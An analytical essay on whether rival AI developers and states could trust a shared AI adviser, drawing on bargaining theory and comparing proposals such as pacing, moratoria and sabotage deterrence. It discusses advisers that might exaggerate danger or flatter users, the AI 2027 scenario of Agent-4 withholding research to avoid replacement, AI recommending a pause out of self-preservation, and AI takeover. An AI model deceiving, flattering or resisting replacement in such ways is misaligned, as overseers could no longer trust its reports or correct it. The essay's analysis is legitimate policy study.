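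## Could rivals trust the same AI adviser?

An adviser that recommends terms needs facts that each party would rather hide. It needs to know how far ahead each party is, which affects what that party can expect from an open race, and how much risk each party will bear, which affects how much the others must offer it to slow down. A party that admits to being behind or frightened can expect worse terms. The adviser has to get honest answers despite this incentive, and the parties then have to believe what it tells them.

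### Why rational rivals mislead each other

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders ever fight when war leaves the two sides with less to share. In his example, two states have to divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

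More generally, suppose A would win with probability p, and war would cause losses worth a to A and b to its rival, as fractions of the stakes. Both sides then do better than they would by fighting if a settlement gives A a share between p − a and p + b. Such settlements always exist if war causes losses, the sides can divide the stakes, and neither likes to gamble.

The states may still fail to reach these settlements if they disagree about who would win, like the two parties earlier that each believed they were ahead. If both states in Fearon's example put their own chances of winning above 70%, each would demand more than $50, so no split would satisfy both.

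Fearon considers three sources of such disagreement. Emotion can distort leaders' judgement, for example when they come to believe their own soldiers are braver. Analysts can reach different conclusions because war is complicated. Finally, one side may know something that the other doesn't. A competent adviser could reduce the first two by working through the evidence more carefully than the parties' own staff, but better reasoning can't supply a fact that one side has kept secret. Only this third source can divide leaders who are fully rational, because, as the economist John Harsanyi argued, rational people with the same information should arrive at the same estimate.

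The side with the secret could reveal it, but its rival would have to consider that it might be bluffing. Others who know the secret may not be believable either. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians had a low opinion of the Japanese military. Fearon cites the historian Ian Nish, who thought Japan's policy of concealment might have caused this. The British knew better because they were Japan's allies, but the alliance would also have given Russia a reason to doubt a British warning.

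In an AI race, a party may not know its own strength. Goldstein argues that AI capabilities are hard to measure and can jump suddenly as developers add data and computing power. He was writing about a war between AI systems and humanity, but two companies comparing their models face the same difficulty. Both could honestly give an adviser wrong estimates of their own capabilities.

### What is a delay worth?

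Hidden information can also prevent a simple purchase. Suppose B wants to pay A to delay A's next model. Only A knows how much the delay would cost it, and only B knows how much the delay is worth to B. Everyone else considers each figure equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The delay is worthwhile whenever it is worth more to B than it costs A.

The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure for such a deal can meet all of these conditions:

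1. Voluntary: neither side expects to lose by taking part.
2. Self-financing: no outsider has to add money.
3. Honest: each side does best to report its true figure if the other does.
4. Efficient: the deal happens exactly when it is worthwhile.

A procedure can easily meet every condition except the second if B pays the cost that A reports and A receives the value that B reports. Neither side can improve its own price by lying, and a lie can only make it miss a good deal or commit it to a bad one. But if A's cost is 30 and B's value is 70, B pays 30 and A receives 70, so someone else has to provide the other 40. The average subsidy is about 17 points per negotiation, and no other voluntary, honest and efficient procedure needs less.

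Without a subsidy, the best procedure in this example approves the delay only if B's value exceeds A's cost by at least 25. The two sides therefore lose 44% of all worthwhile deals, even though both behave rationally. These are the least valuable deals, so the two sides still get 84% of the possible gain. A more intelligent adviser would do no better unless it could find out the hidden figures in some other way.

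The theorem assumes private values, meaning that each side's figure depends only on its own circumstances. That is reasonable for how badly a company needs the revenue from its next model, but it applies poorly to how dangerous the model is, because A may know things about the danger that would change what the delay is worth to B.

The theorem also requires the possible figures to overlap. If everyone knows that the delay costs A at most 40 and is worth at least 60 to B, a price of 50 suits both and nobody has to ask about the exact figures. So an adviser that convinced all sides that the danger was very large might escape the theorem without learning anyone's secrets. A government could also escape it by paying the subsidy.

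Additional parties make the problem worse, because a delay that lowers the risk of catastrophe benefits everyone, including those who haven't paid for it. With goods of this kind, the losses from hidden information grow with the number of parties, whereas in a market for ordinary goods they shrink as more buyers and sellers join. Each of the six companies in the White House accord would have a reason to understate how much it valued a rival's delay and leave the others to pay.

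### An adviser that wants peace too much

Even if the adviser finds out how determined one party is, it still has to convince the other. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) argues that a neutral mediator may have no credibility when it asks for a concession, although mediators often say that people believe them because they are neutral.

Kydd compared two cases. In 1982, after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig had an envoy tell Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. The warning was true, but Galtieri didn't believe it. In 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade. Russian officials told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's proposals. Kydd's explanation is that Haig sympathised with Britain, so he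 would have given the same warning even if it had been false, whereas Russia favoured Serbia, so it had no reason to frighten Milošević needlessly. Kydd acknowledges a different account of the 1999 case, in which Russia was no longer on Serbia's side and the threat of invasion mattered little.

A should clearly doubt an adviser that favours B, but it is less clear whether A should doubt a neutral one. Suppose A can rule out a race by making a concession to B, and would lose 10 points by doing so. If A refuses, B may back down or it may race, and A would lose 30 points in a race. A therefore does better by conceding only if the chance that B would race is above one third.

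The adviser has studied B and estimated the chance of a race if A refuses to concede. The estimate is equally likely to be 50% or 10%, so before hearing it, A puts the chance at 30% and refuses. If A could trust the adviser to report honestly, A would concede after hearing "50%" and refuse after hearing "10%", and the overall chance of a race would fall from 30% to 5%.

But an adviser that cares only about preventing a race has no reason to say "10%", because A would then refuse, leaving a 10% chance of a race. If it says "50%" and A believes it, there is no race, so it always says "50%". A knows this, ignores the report and refuses, and the chance of a race goes back to 30%, the same as with no adviser.

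An adviser that counted A's losses as its own would be more helpful. If the chance of a race were 10%, it would tell A to refuse, because A would be giving up 10 points to avoid an expected loss of 3. A could therefore believe the adviser when it did recommend a concession. In Kydd's account, a mediator can persuade a party to hold back only if the mediator is effectively on that party's side.

This is awkward for an AI adviser whose designers have trained it to prevent catastrophe above all else. It would have the same motive as the neutral mediator to exaggerate a rival's determination, and perhaps also the danger of AI. Even if it never exaggerated, the parties would have to rule out the possibility before they could rely on its advice.

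Kydd's result assumes that the adviser has its own information, can offer only words, and is dealing with parties whose interests conflict. He points out that talk alone usually works when people only need to coordinate, since nobody gains by sending a friend to the wrong meeting place. His objection is therefore much weaker against an adviser that recommends mutual restraint in a trust dilemma, where both sides want the same outcome. It is strongest when the adviser asks one side to accept less because the other side won't.

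A mediator may also be credible if it has something to lose by lying. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that democratic mediators have more to lose from deception because their countries' media are more likely to expose it. The nearest equivalent for an AI system would be a record of its evidence and reasoning that both sides could inspect later. Unlike a diplomat, an AI system could also be tested on thousands of invented disputes in which the testers know the truth and can count its lies. The results would be reassuring only if the system behaved the same way in a real crisis.

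### An adviser that keeps secrets

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, model a mediator that knows only what the parties tell it, favours neither side, and has no money or force. It asks each side in private how strong it is, then recommends a settlement that either can refuse. They compare this mediator with an arbitrator that also questions the sides in private but can enforce its decisions, and find to their surprise that the mediator prevents war just as often.

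Their model can represent a race in which each party may have a hidden lead. Suppose two parties can share 100 units if they agree, but a race would destroy 20 of them. Each party is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only that party knows which it is. If they race and are equally matched, each expects 40 units. If one is strong and the other weak, the strong party expects 64 and the weak one 16.

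If the adviser always proposes an equal split, a strong party refuses, since it could get 64 against a weak rival. There is then a race whenever at least one party is strong, which is 75% of the time. The best adviser in the model behaves as follows:

| What the parties report | What the adviser does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Recommends 50/50 |
| One strong, one weak | Recommends 64/36 for the strong party 69% of the time, otherwise 50/50 |
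| Both strong | Recommends 50/50 43% of the time, otherwise gives up, and a race follows |

The chance of a race falls to 14%, the same as with an arbitrator. In open talks, where the parties tell each other the truth, it can't fall below about 21% in this example.

The adviser succeeds because it doesn't tell a strong party everything it has learned. A strong party offered 50 units can't tell whether its rival is strong or weak. It calculates a 42% chance that the rival is weak, so it expects 0.42 × 64 + 0.58 × 40 = 50 from a race and has no reason to refuse the offer. If it knew the rival was weak, it would insist on 64. So the adviser can't show everyone its reasons, and it would fail if they leaked, as in the earlier game of chicken.

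The same secrecy makes it safer for a weak party to tell the truth, because the adviser may still get it an equal share. A weak party that claimed to be strong would get better terms from a weak rival, but against a strong rival it would risk a race that it would lose badly. In this example the two effects cancel out, so the weak party expects about 45 units whether it lies or not.

Confidentiality doesn't help with every kind of secret. Hörner and colleagues note that Fey and Ramsay found no advantage in separate meetings over direct talks when the private information concerned the costs of war instead of the chances of winning. An AI adviser might therefore help more when rivals hide how far ahead they are than when they hide how much risk they are willing to bear, although both affect the terms of an agreement.

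The result also requires the adviser to give up 57% of the time when both parties are strong, even though it knows that each would get 50 from an equal split and only 40 from a race. If the parties expected it to keep trying, weak parties would lose nothing by claiming to be strong, so they would stop reporting honestly. Hörner and colleagues accept that mediation may be no better than direct talks if the mediator can't commit to quitting.

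Kydd considers this a fundamental problem with such theories because it makes the mediator an automaton. A diplomat who wants peace and has just learned how to get it won't walk away. But a computer program can follow a fixed rule, so it may be closer to the theoretical mediator than any person is. The parties could inspect the rule in advance and check that the program could not deviate from it.

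Rivals might still be reluctant to adopt such an adviser. Hörner and colleagues count only the losses of the two parties in dispute, whereas a reckless AI race could kill people in every country. An adviser that gave weight to those deaths would resist abandoning a deal that would prevent them. Under the theory, though, the adviser must sometimes allow a disaster it could have prevented, because its willingness to do so makes disasters rarer overall. Few governments would find that easy to defend after the talks had failed.

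### Making AI systems better at strategy

Wei Dai's February 2026 proposal, *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, requires much more intelligence from the adviser than these models do. It concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which in turn build others. Dai suggests that if AI systems became good enough at strategy, they might realise that they were too poor at alignment, philosophy or strategy for the process to be safe, and could then help people agree on a pause.

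He had previously hoped to make AI systems better at philosophy so that they could guide people through the whole transition to advanced AI, but he came to think this might be too hard. Training AI in high-level strategy is difficult for some of the same reasons, since there is little feedback on whether a strategic judgement was right and training depends on human evaluators. But strategy has a clearer goal than philosophy, and developers can build on simpler strategic skills that are easier to train.

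Others had suggested that AI systems should refuse to work on making AI more capable. Dai sees two weaknesses in that idea. Many people don't refuse such work, and an AI system may likewise not be competent enough to see why it should. A company would also treat refusal as a fault in the system and train it away. In Dai's plan, people instead deliberately improve the systems' strategic ability, and the systems work through advice and persuasion.

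The plan assumes that AI systems of roughly human ability are already aligned. Dai warns that if they aren't, better strategic skills would help them take over. A commenter replied with a more specific danger, that a somewhat misaligned system with good strategic skills might work out how to make more powerful successors obey it. The commenter was unsure which path was riskier and expected strategic competence to improve anyway as AI advances.

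Another reply asked how the plan would apply to *AI 2027*, a scenario of how superintelligence might arrive. In one version, a system called Agent-4 works out how to align AI with its own goals and, until it has done so, holds back research that people could use to replace it. Such a system is already strategically competent, but it isn't working for people. A further commenter guessed that an AI could improve itself a great deal in a way that was reasonably safe for the AI. That may not be safe for anyone else, so good strategic judgement alone wouldn't make the AI recommend a pause.

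A system might even recommend a pause for selfish reasons. David Manheim, who argued for refusal, points out that an AI system that helps build its successor guarantees its own replacement. If AI systems care about being replaced, they have an interest in a pause. By Kydd's reasoning, a party that such a system tells to slow down then has grounds to discount the advice, even when it is correct.

The commenter who attributed the whole problem to a lack of coordination, not of understanding, also expected AI systems to have far more influence over the world than people do, but not to gain it by advising. The commenter predicted that in most cases where AI systems successfully refused to improve themselves before solving alignment, they would succeed because they had taken over. No model or data supported this pessimistic prediction, but it identifies a gap in Dai's proposal, which doesn't say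 how advice that people have already heard from other people would become more effective coming from a machine.

### Shared standards of reasoning

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber calls for AI advisers with good epistemics, meaning that they consistently use reliable methods to find out what is true and avoid deceiving themselves. He also wants shared epistemics, a common foundation that lets different AI advisers, and the people who use them, trust each other's reasoning. If people rightly trusted such advisers, he argues, the advisers would warn against an uncontrolled burst of AI self-improvement if and only if it was dangerous, and humanity could use the warning to coordinate.

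His argument allows each party to keep its own adviser. That fits Kydd's result, because a government can more easily believe a system that is loyal to it than one that belongs to nobody. The advisers would coordinate through their shared standards. Each adviser could work out that the others, reasoning equally well, would reach the same conclusion, and each government could work this out too. A party in a trust dilemma would then have reason to expect restraint from its rivals as well as to want it.

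Goldhaber describes how this might work in two scenarios. In the first, nearly every member of the public has an adviser and hears from it that a reckless race would leave them worse off. They also know that everyone else has heard the same, so people who had kept their doubts to themselves begin to speak up. In the second, governments consult their own advisers about moves such as sabotaging a rival's AI project before it can dominate the others. The advisers explain the strategic situation the governments face and recommend hardware and institutions that would let them verify each other's behaviour. Goldhaber presents both scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts, and insists that nobody should build advisers to promote a predetermined conclusion, since that would destroy the trust the idea depends on.

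He says shared advice would turn an adversarial game into a cooperative one. That holds only if the correct payoffs form a trust dilemma, since advice can't make restraint the better choice in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Shared reasoning also doesn't reveal private facts. Goldhaber cites a theorem of Aumann's as a possible reason to think good reasoners will agree. Fearon describes the theorem as showing that rational people can't knowingly "agree to disagree" about how likely something is. But they have to know each other's honest estimates, which rivals have reasons to falsify.

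Common standards could help more with the disagreements that Fearon attributed to complexity. Two governments could give the same public evidence to different AI systems and get incompatible assessments of who was ahead. Goldstein fears that people and machines could likewise disagree, and recommends designing AI systems that analyse information in ways similar to humans. If rival advisers used methods that both sides understood, experts could at least trace a disagreement to a particular assumption and debate it.

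Goldhaber's later post, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), considered what would happen if advisers disagreed. Some groups would listen to cautious systems while others raced ahead, which he says would turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But the game might become a prisoner's dilemma only for the parties whose advisers had told them that racing was safe. This is the same one-sided failure that arose earlier between two states with different estimates of the danger.

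The risk of fragmentation is considerable with many parties. Suppose six parties each use a separate adviser, and each adviser has an independent 10% chance of wrongly reporting that racing is safe. The chance that all six parties hear a warning is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. With a single adviser, that chance would be 90%, but the other 10% of the time all six would make the same mistake, with no dissenting adviser to alert them. To address fragmentation, Goldhaber proposes building outside institutions, such as new scientific bodies and structured debates, that could settle disputes between advisers. He thinks these may be easier to steer towards good reasoning than the models themselves.

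There is some evidence that separately trained AI systems can arrive at similar pictures of the world. Goldhaber pointed to research on nearly sixty scientific models, which represented small molecules in very similar ways although they had learned from different data. The models that predict the forces between atoms became more alike as they became more accurate. However, models in chemistry have plenty of data and a fixed reality to match, so these results are little help in predicting whether an American and a Chinese system would agree on whether Beijing would keep a promise.

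Dai replied to Goldhaber that AI systems learn much less from each example than people do and make up for it with enormous amounts of data. They can therefore become superhuman at games, mathematics and programming while remaining weak at philosophy and long-term strategy, where data are scarce. A breakthrough that fixed this weakness might make AI more capable in every field before people were ready. Goldhaber later suggested two alternatives: investing heavily in examples and feedback for reasoning about unclear questions, or surrounding existing models with software that gets better judgement out of them. He admitted that he had no ready examples of the first approach.

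### Who would train it, and who would run it?

The AIs best suited to be advisers belong to companies in the race. Goldhaber expects developers to have a strong incentive to train away any concerns their systems have about AI development. One of Dai's commenters worried that such training might work, leaving the systems heavily biased against accurate assessments of the risk. The adviser would then sincerely tell its owner what the owner wanted to hear. More crudely, an owner could order the system not to discuss the subject.

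An AI adviser can be biased without anyone intending it. Sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter their users and agree with them, would be particularly harmful here. Two rivals could ask the same model the same question and each become more confident of winning, the kind of mutual overconfidence that eliminates Fearon's range of peaceful settlements. Goldhaber would like advisers to behave more like doctors, who serve a patient's health instead of every wish and also have duties to the public. He considers how to balance those duties one of the main unsolved questions. A ruthless owner would want the adviser to put loyalty first, a possibility that Dearnaley's idea of superhuman advice for every participant left open.

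Goldhaber lists other reasons for scepticism. People may be unable to tell whether advice is wise, many organisations will claim that their AI is truthful, and making an adviser trustworthy may take longer than making it more capable. Reliance on advisers could also be the first step towards people losing control over decisions. A government that follows advice whose reasoning it can't check has in practice given the adviser some of the power of a mediator that can act.

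Where the system runs matters as much as how its developers trained it. Suppose the United States and China agreed on one model, inspected it together and each ran a copy on its own computers. Neither would have to reveal a secret to the other, and both could check that they had the same adviser. But each copy would have only the information its own government gave it, so it could not serve as the confidential mediator, which needs information from both sides. If a single copy received information from both, whoever controlled the machine it ran on might be able to read everything. Both governments would then have to trust the hardware, and the technology for verifying it is not yet ready.

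Researchers could test for national bias fairly simply by describing a crisis to a model, swapping the names of the two countries and seeing whether its advice changed. Repeating this with models from different countries would show whether each favoured its own side. Simulated crises could show whether a model pushed its user towards escalation. Neither test would show whether real leaders would follow the advice when it went against them.

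Experiments in which AI systems mediate between people face the same limit. The Habermas Machine of 2024 drafted statements to help people with different opinions find common ground. People in such discussions mostly want others to know what they think, and they lose little if the discussion fails. Rivals in an AI race have capabilities to hide and could lose a great deal by being candid. Success in such discussions is therefore much stronger evidence that a machine can find wording several sides accept than that rivals would tell it the truth.

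Skill at persuasion is an even weaker reason to trust an adviser. If a very persuasive adviser convinces one party, that party has to ask whether the argument was good or just skillfully presented. Its rival faces the same doubt, and may also wonder whether the first party's leaders will still be convinced next month. Arguments that independent experts on both sides can check step by step would be more useful, even if they were less persuasive.

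Even an adviser that every side trusted would solve only part of the problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's explanations of war to the period before one state builds superintelligence. It finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, which it attributes more to the commitment problem than to private information. A trusted adviser could tell a state exactly how far it is about to fall behind, but that might only give the state a reason to attack sooner.

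## Which concrete strategies have been proposed to all sides, and do they qualify?

Even an adviser that every side trusted would need a strategy to recommend. Company leaders and researchers have proposed at least six, ranging from a speed limit on AI research to mutual threats of sabotage. The tests of gain, self-enforcement, checking and impartiality apply to all of them.

### Matched pacing among companies

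Under the plan Amodei published in September 2026, each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that letting others check a company's work isn't the same as slowing down, and that under this plan real slowing always depends on somebody else.

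The evaluators would still help a lot with checking. They would have desks, badges and company computers, could talk to staff, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not unfavorable findings. Limits on speed are harder to arrange because competitors that agree to slow down together may break competition law, so Amodei wants the US government to grant an exemption.

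The September essay also raised the idea of an international speed limit on AI that helps build its successors, which Amodei compared to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles, as Infobae reports. In November he proposed a speed limit in US law. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

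The comparison is apt because a fixed wait slows a fast loop much more than a slow one. Suppose each model did all the work of building the next. If that took 120 days, a 60- to 90-day wait would make each generation take 50–75% longer, and a 14-day wait only 12% longer. If it took 10 days, the 60- to 90-day wait would make each generation take 7 to 10 times as long. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

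A company could breach these terms by starting a large training run early. It could also describe ordinary research as safety work, and Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work.

Some companies would probably accept only a weaker version. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk said research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would remove the most important part of the plan. Rivals can't respond to progress they can't see, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing collapses if discovery is delayed long enough. Anthropic might not accept falling behind either. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin that the company commented "you can't do safety from second place".

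Critics also say that pacing protects the leading companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that regulating labs with large legal teams would let them write the rules and shut everyone else out. He added that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who would control the kill switch.

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage, but a company that is behind may have little reason to join a slowdown that preserves the leaders' advantage. A leaked Anthropic draft bill would also have overridden significant parts of state law, though by November Amodei was arguing that federal law should mostly be a minimum, with states free to go further. And if Congress copied Anthropic's rule, the wait would apply only to models that advance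 the frontier, so a company that was catching up could continue at full speed while the leaders waited, which would narrow their advantage. Requiring expensive audits of every developer would widen it.

The plan's bigger problem is its terms for China. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the US and its allies, and he backs restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. A Chinese developer that joined on those terms would be agreeing to stay behind in exchange for only a lower risk of disaster. An adviser couldn't honestly recommend this to Beijing unless Beijing greatly feared losing control of AI or got something more in return.

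The AI employees' letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, is easier to accept because nobody has to slow down yet. Its signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require. One of them, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter helps make it common knowledge that coordination may be needed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan both signed, so each company can see that senior people at the other share the concern. The letter is a step toward a common strategy but doesn't contain one.

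### A verified moratorium between states

Under a moratorium, states would stop developing AI beyond an agreed level and let each other check that they had stopped. In the US, Representative Yassamin Ansari has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Trump administration, however, would almost certainly refuse a moratorium.

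Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that this seems to be an objection to an American pause that China doesn't join. It would be much weaker against a pause both countries could verify. The blogger wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party took part.

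Amodei might still say no, for two other reasons that verification wouldn't address. He believes developers can build AI safely, and he doesn't want to delay its benefits. His father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived. In the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, two equal states will pause together only if their fear of catastrophe (C) reaches about 1.6 when the danger of racing is 15%, or about 38 when the danger is 1%. A government that shared Amodei's confidence in careful development could therefore reject a moratorium even if it trusted the inspectors completely.

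The clearest breach would be a hidden training run, which governments can't yet reliably detect in each other's countries. The sides could also disagree about what the agreed level means, since a developer can often make a finished model more capable without training a new one. The terms would also need to specify what ends the moratorium, because a laggard has less reason to join if the leader can expect to win afterwards.

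### Threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher way of stopping a race, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). As the RAND analyst Mazarr describes MAIM in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, no state would dare to seek sole control of superintelligence because its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They could secretly spoil its training runs or physically damage its data centres.

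The threat of sabotage can deter a side from racing even if the sabotage might fail. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a side scores 5 points if it races alone and 3 if both sides show restraint. Suppose sabotage succeeds against a lone racer with probability q and leaves it with 0 points. Racing alone is then worth 5(1 − q) points on average, which is less than 3 when q is above 40%.

Mistakes make deterrence harder. Suppose a state that holds back still has a 20% chance of being attacked because its rival misreads the evidence. Restraint is then worth only 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and q has to be above 52% to deter racing. Poor intelligence both lets racing states escape attack and gets innocent states attacked. If a state that holds back is as likely to be attacked as one that races, the threat gives it no reason to hold back.

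Mazarr doubts that either side's intelligence about the other's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war, and he sees no obvious threshold at which to strike. He also doesn't find the threat of attack believable, because neither the US nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could also prevent the attack, which gives each side a reason to speed up.

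Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state will act to disable a rival's project anyway if it believes its survival is at stake. If they are right, an adviser could at least warn each side of this danger. But recommending the strategy to both sides would mean telling each to prepare attacks that could start a war by mistake. A state confident in its defences would refuse to be bound by it, and the companies whose data centres were the targets presumably would too. Part of the strategy, keeping advanced chips from spreading, is also advice for one side, since it mainly suits the countries that already control them.

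### Restraint with resilience

Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, would replace the threat of attack with a formal promise by the US and China not to attack each other's AI projects. The two might also cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would learn as much as possible about the other's progress and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, each would make itself hard to cripple by improving its cybersecurity, protecting its infrastructure, and dispersing and hiding its AI computers. Mazarr wrote the plan for the US, but an adviser could give China the same advice.

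A large part of this strategy is self-enforcing, because each side benefits from better defences whatever its rival does. Better defences also make the promise not to attack easier to keep, since there is little reason to launch an attack that will probably fail and against which the victim can retaliate. Mazarr draws this idea from the Cold War, when peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike. Open attacks would be easy to recognise as breaches, but the victim of covert sabotage might mistake it for a technical fault.

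However, two parts of the plan conflict. Each side wants to see the other's AI projects while hiding its own, and the two sides can't both succeed at this. A country that disperses and conceals its data centres to survive an attack also makes it harder for inspectors to verify a later agreement on pacing.

The plan also depends on AI advancing gradually. If one side could make a sudden leap, the other might attack first, despite its promises. Mazarr argues that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment will offer total dominance. He expects a series of separate dangers instead, such as AI systems that spontaneously cause harm. The OpenAI agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 fits this description. But Amodei claims that AI has advanced drastically faster since that summer because it now helps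 to build its successors, which is a reason to doubt that the steps will stay small.

Mazarr's terms don't require anyone to slow down, so hardly anyone would refuse them. For the same reason, they do little about loss of control beyond preparing society to survive it.

### Sharing discoveries with the laggard

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, proposes a bargain modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the treaty, states that renounce nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power, partly through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the proposed bargain, the laggard in an AI race would give up the most dangerous line of research, and the leader would share other discoveries with it.

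Sharing research with the laggard has an advantage over paying it to stop, because the laggard can still threaten to resume the race. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and the laggard could no longer compete if it were more than 12 months behind. If the leader hands over each piece of research once it is six months old, the laggard stays six months behind and can always start racing again. If the leader instead makes regular payments, the gap grows by a month every month, and after six months the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it won't agree. A single large payment fails because the laggard could take the money and go on racing.

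Whether the bargain is possible depends partly on how far the laggard is behind the leader. Stafford and Trager find that when technological leadership is very valuable, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is nearly level would presumably rather try to win, while one that is very far behind can't force the leader to make a deal. When near-term advances in AI are worth little, the leader can persuade the laggard to stay out if the laggard is far enough behind.

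The leader could break the bargain by withholding its best findings, and the laggard could break it by secretly continuing the forbidden research. Stafford and Trager show that the bargain can survive imperfect monitoring. They add that to hide a discovery, a leader would probably have to forgo selling products based on it, which makes hiding expensive.

The shared knowledge could help the laggard race. Critics made the same complaint about civilian nuclear aid. Stafford and Trager answer that only 9 of the roughly 40 countries able to build nuclear weapons have done so, although they acknowledge that alliances also contributed to this. The comparison is weaker for AI, because a better method for training AI models could be equally useful to a hospital and a weapons laboratory, whereas a country with a nuclear power station still needs to do more work to build a bomb. The parties would have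 to find discoveries to share that are valuable enough to keep the laggard out of the race but don't bring anyone much closer to the forbidden technology.

Washington would refuse this bargain today. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

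### A paid matchmaker

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes an intermediary that arranges cooperation between AI labs, such as sharing data or computing power, and charges them for the danger their cooperation adds. The charge works like a Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm an activity does to others. The intermediary would spend the money on alignment research.

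Cooperation adds danger because it makes both labs more capable, so they deploy AGI sooner and have less time for safety work. The fee for a deal is

r = λe^(−λτ) × D × 2(k − 1)/μ.

D is the damage from a catastrophe, and τ is how long safety research lasts before deployment. That research proceeds at rate λ, so the chance of a safe deployment is 1 − e^(−λτ). The deal multiplies the labs' combined value by k, and μ is the rate at which their value grows anyway. The formula's last term, 2(k − 1)/μ, is how much sooner the deal brings deployment.

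Suppose two labs are worth 10 each, and a deal would raise their combined value by 10%, or 2 points. If their value grows by 40% a year, the deal brings deployment forward by 2 × 0.1/0.4 = 0.5 years. With λ = 0.4 and τ = 4 years, deployment has an 80% chance of being safe, and losing half a year of safety work lowers that chance by about 4 percentage points. If D is 20, the fee is therefore about 0.8. The labs keep the other 1.2 points, so they accept.

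They would refuse if D were 100, because the fee would be about 4, twice what the deal is worth. The limit in this example is a D of about 50, five times the value of each lab. So the matchmaker would have plenty of customers when the danger was moderate and none when it was severe. It would then do no harm, but it would also collect no money for safety research. (The formula also charges for both labs' rise in value together. If only the speed-up of each lab on its own matters, half the fee would be enough, and the limit would double.)

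A lab could cheat by going back to the same partner without the matchmaker. In the example with D at 20, it would save about 0.4 points once. If the matchmaker then excluded it, it would lose about 0.6 points on every later deal, so the threat of exclusion deters cheating as long as the lab expects more deals. A leading lab might refuse to take part, because it usually has more to teach than its partner and a lead to lose. Kapelko assumes that partners split the gain equally, which wouldn't compensate the leader for either.

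The mechanism is meant to eliminate what Tan called the suicide region, where states deploy AGI even though they expect it to leave them worse off. Kapelko proves that the mechanism does this in finite time if the loser of the race keeps some share of the prize. For example, if deployment costs 10, the loser's share is 10% and D is 20, the fund would have to raise the chance of a safe deployment from 80% to about 94%. If the winner takes everything, the region disappears only when AGI is perfectly safe.

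The proof also assumes that the money buys safety without making AI much more capable. This is doubtful, because research that makes models more reliable also makes them more useful, and Kapelko shows that beyond a certain point a bigger fund no longer helps. The matchmaker therefore needs experts who can tell safety research from capability research and whom every lab trusts. It also does more than advise, since it collects fees and can exclude a lab.

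### How the six compare

The table applies the four tests to conditions in late 2026.

| Strategy | Gain | Self-enforcement | Checking | Impartiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pacing | Plausible for leading US companies; doubtful for China | Only if the danger is high and breaches come to light quickly | Partial, through evaluators | Fails while the plan requires China to stay behind |
| Verified moratorium | For parties that fear loss of control enough | Only if each expects the others to stop | Not yet reliable between states | Passes |
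| Threats of sabotage | Doubtful, because a mistake could start a war | Only if the threat is believable and accurate | Weak, with no clear threshold | Partly |
| Restraint with resilience | Small, because the race continues | Mostly passes | Good for open attacks, poor for covert ones | Passes |
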